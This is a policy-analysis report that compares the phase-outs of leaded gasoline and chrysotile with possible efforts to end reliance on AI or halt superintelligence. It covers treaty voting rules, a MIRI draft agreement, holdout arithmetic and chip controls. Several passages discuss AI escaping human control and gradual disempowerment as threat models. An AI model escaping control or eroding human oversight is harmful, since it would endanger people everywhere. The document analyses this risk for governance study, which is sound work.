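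## What holdouts and exporters imply for ending reliance on AI

No major government wants to end the use of AI, so there is no attempt to study. The histories of leaded gasoline and chrysotile suggest that ending it would take many decades, that AI companies would keep selling to countries that still allowed it, and that a few governments could block a treaty. These three inferences are original to this report. People who write about halting AI mostly look to arms control for precedents, and some of what they say counts against these inferences.

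### Would an exit from AI take longer than 46 years?

The argument for a slow exit is:

1. Leaded gasoline took 46 years to disappear from ordinary pumps, counting from the first American limit.
2. Its buyers had a substitute that cost little more.
3. Many users of AI have no substitute that cheap.
4. The more it costs people to give up a product, the longer the world takes to end it.
5. So the world would take more than 46 years to give up AI.

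The cost of substitutes is only weakly linked to how long a phase-out takes, since chrysotile's substitutes also cost little more and it is still on sale. Ending reliance on AI might still be slow for a reason other than cost: carmakers and oil companies had reasons to accept unleaded fuel, but it is hard to name a large industry that would earn more if AI disappeared.

Whether AI has a cheap substitute depends on when people stop using it. Most firms that use AI could probably still go back to working without it fairly quickly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect this to get harder even before AI can do a job well. If firms and students think machines will take over a skill, they have little reason to spend money or years learning it.

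Unleaded gasoline got cheaper over time, which helped countries that phased out lead late. The main substitute for AI is human skill, which becomes scarcer as fewer people practise or teach it. A country that started phasing out AI late could therefore find it harder to give up than one that started early.

The figure of 46 years also counts up to the last sale of leaded gasoline, and most of the gain probably came well before that. More than four-fifths of the world's gasoline was already unleaded by 2001, and the last ten years of the phase-out removed lead from only about a thousandth of it. These shares of fuel somewhat overstate the early progress in reducing harm, because the gasoline still sold in much of Africa in 2001 contained a great deal of lead. Still, children's blood lead fell in Japan and the United States before Algeria stopped selling leaded gasoline.

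If dependence on AI mainly harms the people who depend on it, a country could likewise protect its own workers' skills without waiting for the rest of the world. How long the last country takes to stop relying on AI would then be a poor measure of success.

### Would AI companies turn to weaker markets?

The two exporting industries suggest a second argument:

1. As home demand fell, the makers of TEL and chrysotile sold more of their output to countries with fewer restrictions.
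2. Britain and the Brazilian state of Goiás allowed exports of products that their own people could no longer buy.
3. AI companies would also lose customers at home during a phase-out, and could serve foreign ones cheaply with models they had already trained.
4. So they would turn to countries without restrictions, and their governments would let them.

Nobody can test this directly while AI companies are gaining customers at home, but current government policy gives some reason to doubt it. The United States does the reverse of what Britain did with TEL, letting Americans use almost any model while limiting chip sales to China. A government may well withhold AI from a rival because it fears what the rival could do with it, which was not a concern with leaded gasoline. Such limits would not protect a small, friendly country from an American company looking to sell spare data-centre capacity.

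Another difference is that Octel had built its factories long before, so it could live on a dwindling group of customers. The leading AI companies spend heavily on each new generation of models, and sales in poorer countries would be unlikely to pay for that. They could still do as Octel did if they ended new investment, kept the old models running, and collected fees for as long as anyone paid. Their customers would get ageing models, which might not be cheaper, since Octel raised its prices as its sales volumes fell.

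Open-weight models weaken the comparison further. They keep working without their developer, so campaigners have no supplier like Octel to put pressure on. The developer also earns nothing directly from each copy in use, so it has less reason to bribe officials to keep using the model. Companies that sell chips, electricity or technical support would still have a reason to lobby.

Of these, chips are the easiest for customs officers to stop. AI chips typically last only a few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If a country under an embargo lost a fifth of its chips each year and could not replace them, it would have 11 percent left after ten years (0.8¹⁰). But owners often retire chips because better ones are on sale, and a country that could not buy better ones would presumably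 use its old ones for longer.

### Could a few governments block a treaty?

The Rotterdam Convention suggests the third argument:

1. Under a consensus rule, one member can stop a decision.
2. At least one government with a large AI industry would oppose any serious limit on AI.
3. So a treaty that worked by consensus would contain no serious limit.

President Trump's rejection of global regulation makes the claim about opposition easy to believe. But negotiators can choose a different rule, and they have done so before:

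| Rule | Example | Options for an unwilling country |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Annex III of the Rotterdam Convention | Block the decision for everyone |
| Opt-in list | The proposed Annex VIII | Stay out and trade as before |
| Majority vote that binds all members | Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol | Obey, or leave the treaty |
| Trade limits on non-members | The Montreal Protocol | Stay out and lose trade with members |

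An opt-in list avoids the veto, but the main exporters can still ignore it, and even Annex VIII failed to win enough votes in 2023.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went much further. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If members cannot agree on a faster timetable for a chemical already covered, a two-thirds majority can adopt one that also binds those who voted against it. Since the early 1990s, such a vote has also needed separate majorities of the richer and the poorer members. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

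The protocol also required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, with an exception for non-members that could show they were meeting the same limits. Poorer members got money from a common fund and ten extra years to comply. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

The economist Scott Barrett, who has studied why such agreements succeed or fail, compares many international problems to a prisoner's dilemma (Barrett 1999). In this game, each player does best by leaving the effort to others, so all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. No world government can force countries to do their share.

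Trade limits can change a country's calculation. Suppose that it saves $1 billion a year by staying outside a treaty, and would lose $4 billion a year if it could not trade the affected goods with anyone. If a share *m* of that trade is with members, staying out costs it 4*m* billion. It gains by joining once

4*m* > 1

which means once members account for more than a quarter of its trade. Each new member raises *m* for the countries still outside. They then need only to be confident that enough others will join. Countries manage this kind of coordination more easily than they enforce promises, according to *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on one of Barrett's later papers.

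Trade limits would do less against chrysotile than they did against CFCs, because Russia and Kazakhstan could keep selling it to other countries that didn't accept the limits. The largest CFC producers joined the Montreal Protocol early, and some of them expected to sell the replacements.

For AI, the effect of a trade rule would depend on who joined first. A country without chip factories would lose a lot by staying outside a treaty that included the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. China would lose less, because it makes some of its own chips, and it could supply other outsiders. A trade rule could help bring in smaller countries after the United States and China had agreed, but it could not easily replace an agreement between them.

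### A draft agreement and the countries outside it

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that believes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, is likely to cause human extinction. Their draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had a similar aim and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

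The MIRI draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. It forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires prior approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a new model could use only about a quarter as much. The draft also restricts research on better training methods and faster chips.

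Under the draft, people could keep using existing AI, including current versions of ChatGPT. Inspectors would monitor groups of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. An eight-chip H200 server can run a trillion-parameter model with about half that computing power and 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just under the limit of 1,280. A ministry could keep relying on such a model with no inspector present. The draft, which aims to stop AI development, would therefore do little to end dependence on AI.

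Scher and colleagues hope that most countries would follow the United States and China into the agreement. They set out increasingly severe measures for those that did not:

- Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the equipment to make them.
- Non-members could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres, though members could end this too.
- If a country seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could turn to sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council.
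- As a last resort, they could sabotage or seize its chips, or destroy them in a military strike.

The refusal to sell chips resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade limits. The use of force has no counterpart in either phase-out, and no government would have bombed an Algerian refinery to stop it from making leaded gasoline.

The legal case for force would also be weakest against non-members, which would not be bound by the members' promise not to retaliate against such a strike. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and many governments would dispute that training a model counts as one.

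The draft also allows vetoes, because a council that at first consists only of the United States and China would decide by consensus. A deadlock would leave the existing limits in force, whereas under the Rotterdam Convention it leaves a chemical unlisted. Even so, fixed limits could become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a run at the legal limit could achieve what would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start (3⁵). Either government could then weaken the agreement by refusing to lower the limit. The ban on research is meant to slow this trend, and the draft's technical director could lower limits in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the council's approval.

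A non-member could also cause members to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement that the NATO countries and China have signed but some less advanced countries have not. Finke recommends letting a member withdraw at four months' notice, because builders have finished a large data centre in about that time. Members could then resume development in time to stay ahead if an outsider bought enough chips to catch up.

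This is a sensible precaution for each member, but it means one holdout could end the agreement without having a vote in it. The phase-out of leaded gasoline didn't have this problem, because Algeria's continued sale of leaded gasoline never gave Germany a reason to go back to it.

### When one holdout matters

Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* divides global public goods, which benefit every country, partly by whose effort they depend on. Some depend on everyone's combined effort. A review with the same title gives the example of limiting climate change, which could succeed without Monaco or Montenegro because they emit so little. Others, such as the eradication of smallpox, depend on the country that does the least. Smallpox could have spread again from the last place where it survived.

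In the first case, the result depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, and in the second, on the smallest effort by any country. Leaded gasoline is closer to the first case. Each country that stopped using it reduced the world's total harm, mostly by protecting its own people, and that benefit remained even though Yemen kept using it.

Dependence on AI may work much the same way. If Danish doctors let a skill lapse, Kenyan doctors still have theirs. But an AI system that escaped human control or helped someone make a biological weapon could harm people everywhere. Scher and colleagues compare the creation of even one superintelligence outside the agreement to a large nuclear war.

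That seems to make every holdout decisive, but the arithmetic is less simple. Suppose that *n* countries stay outside an agreement and each has an independent chance *p* of building a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| Chance for each country | Six holdouts | One holdout |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 5% |
| 50% | 98% | 50% |
| 90% | More than 99.99% | 90% |

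Persuading five of the six countries to stop removes most of the danger if each is unlikely to succeed, much as it would with lead, but achieves little if each is very likely to succeed. Countries would not really act independently, since one might stop because its rival had stopped, or steal its rival's model. The calculation still suggests that a holdout matters in proportion to its ability to build such a system. A poor country with no large data centres may matter very little, while the United States and China each matter enormously.

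Kulveit and his co-authors would see dependence on AI as more than a local problem. They argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI met these needs instead, a government would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some countries that live on oil revenue. Firms and countries that kept humans in charge would lose out to those that did not. They expect the eventual loss of human influence to be "global and permanent". On this view, a country that gave up AI on its own would put itself at a disadvantage and still not escape that loss.

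*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that this is a separate danger. It argues that the convincing versions either rely on AI systems that do not do what people want or end with a few people holding power rather than nobody. Defenders of the idea can answer that a ministry's AI might serve the ministry and not the minister supposedly in charge. British governments similarly act in the name of a king who has little say in what they do.

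Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the forces that speed up the loss of control but omit those that would slow it, such as public resistance and conflict. Countries with different political systems may also adopt AI at very different speeds. The history of asbestos partly supports this objection. American buyers abandoned asbestos while it was still legal, and a forecast based on 1973 sales would not have predicted that. But workers can resist a product more easily when employers still need them, and AI could reduce that need.

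The case for treating dependence as local is therefore good when the concern is the skills people are losing today, but weaker for a future in which AI runs much of the economy. Even now, a country that holds back might lose business to one that doesn't. Its workers wouldn't lose their skills as a result, but its voters might not accept the lost business for long.

### Is AI too useful to give up?

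Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, considers stopping the use of AI far harder than stopping its development. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he asks how anyone could prevent competing people, firms and nations from using whatever works best. This competition is a good reason not to rely on leaded gasoline as a precedent. Keeping lead in fuel saved a country perhaps a cent or two per litre and gave it no lasting advantage over its neighbours, whereas a country that kept AI while others gave it up might gain a richer economy and a stronger army.

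The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks people underestimate how often states have held back from useful technologies. People remember failures of arms control more readily than weapons that nobody built. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes projects that governments delayed, limited or dropped. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States stopped trying to control the weather for military purposes, and the Soviet Union cancelled an early computer network.

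Maas has collected about 160 possible cases, but many still need proper study, and some may show only that a technology did not work well. For example, his essay links the decline of early electric cars to a preference for cars that seemed more masculine and could tour the countryside, but the electric cars also had poor batteries.

Maas himself warns against too much optimism. Some of the projects that governments dropped needed years of spending before they could earn anything, belonged to a single institution, or disgusted the public, whereas AI already makes money at many stages of development and many companies build it. His cases also mostly concern technologies that never came into wide use, so they are better precedents for not building superintelligence than for taking chatbots away from people who use them at work every day.

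Katja Grace, an AI researcher, questioned the argument from rivalry in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. If a system is likely to kill everyone, including its builders, there is no advantage in building it first, and a government that understood this would have a selfish reason to stop. Her argument works only if leaders believe in the danger. It also does little to discourage ordinary dependence on AI, because a company that replaces its typists with software makes money whether or not superintelligence would be fatal.

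Supporters of a halt can argue that they have one clear advantage over asbestos campaigners, because the supply of chips is concentrated. AI chips depend on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Scher and colleagues add that only two or three companies dominate the fast memory these chips need, and that perhaps two or three factories have the type of production line that makes most AI chips. Almost nobody could build a chip industry in secret, whereas mining chrysotile takes only a deposit and some machinery.

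But a government that can cut off a supply may not want to, as Britain's inaction over TEL showed. The advantage may also shrink. If training needs keep falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 41 in five years (10,000 ÷ 243).

Controlling chips is also much more useful for stopping new models than for ending the use of old ones. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place or on a fast network, and inspectors have a fair chance of finding them. But a published model can run on a single server in any hospital, bank or ministry.
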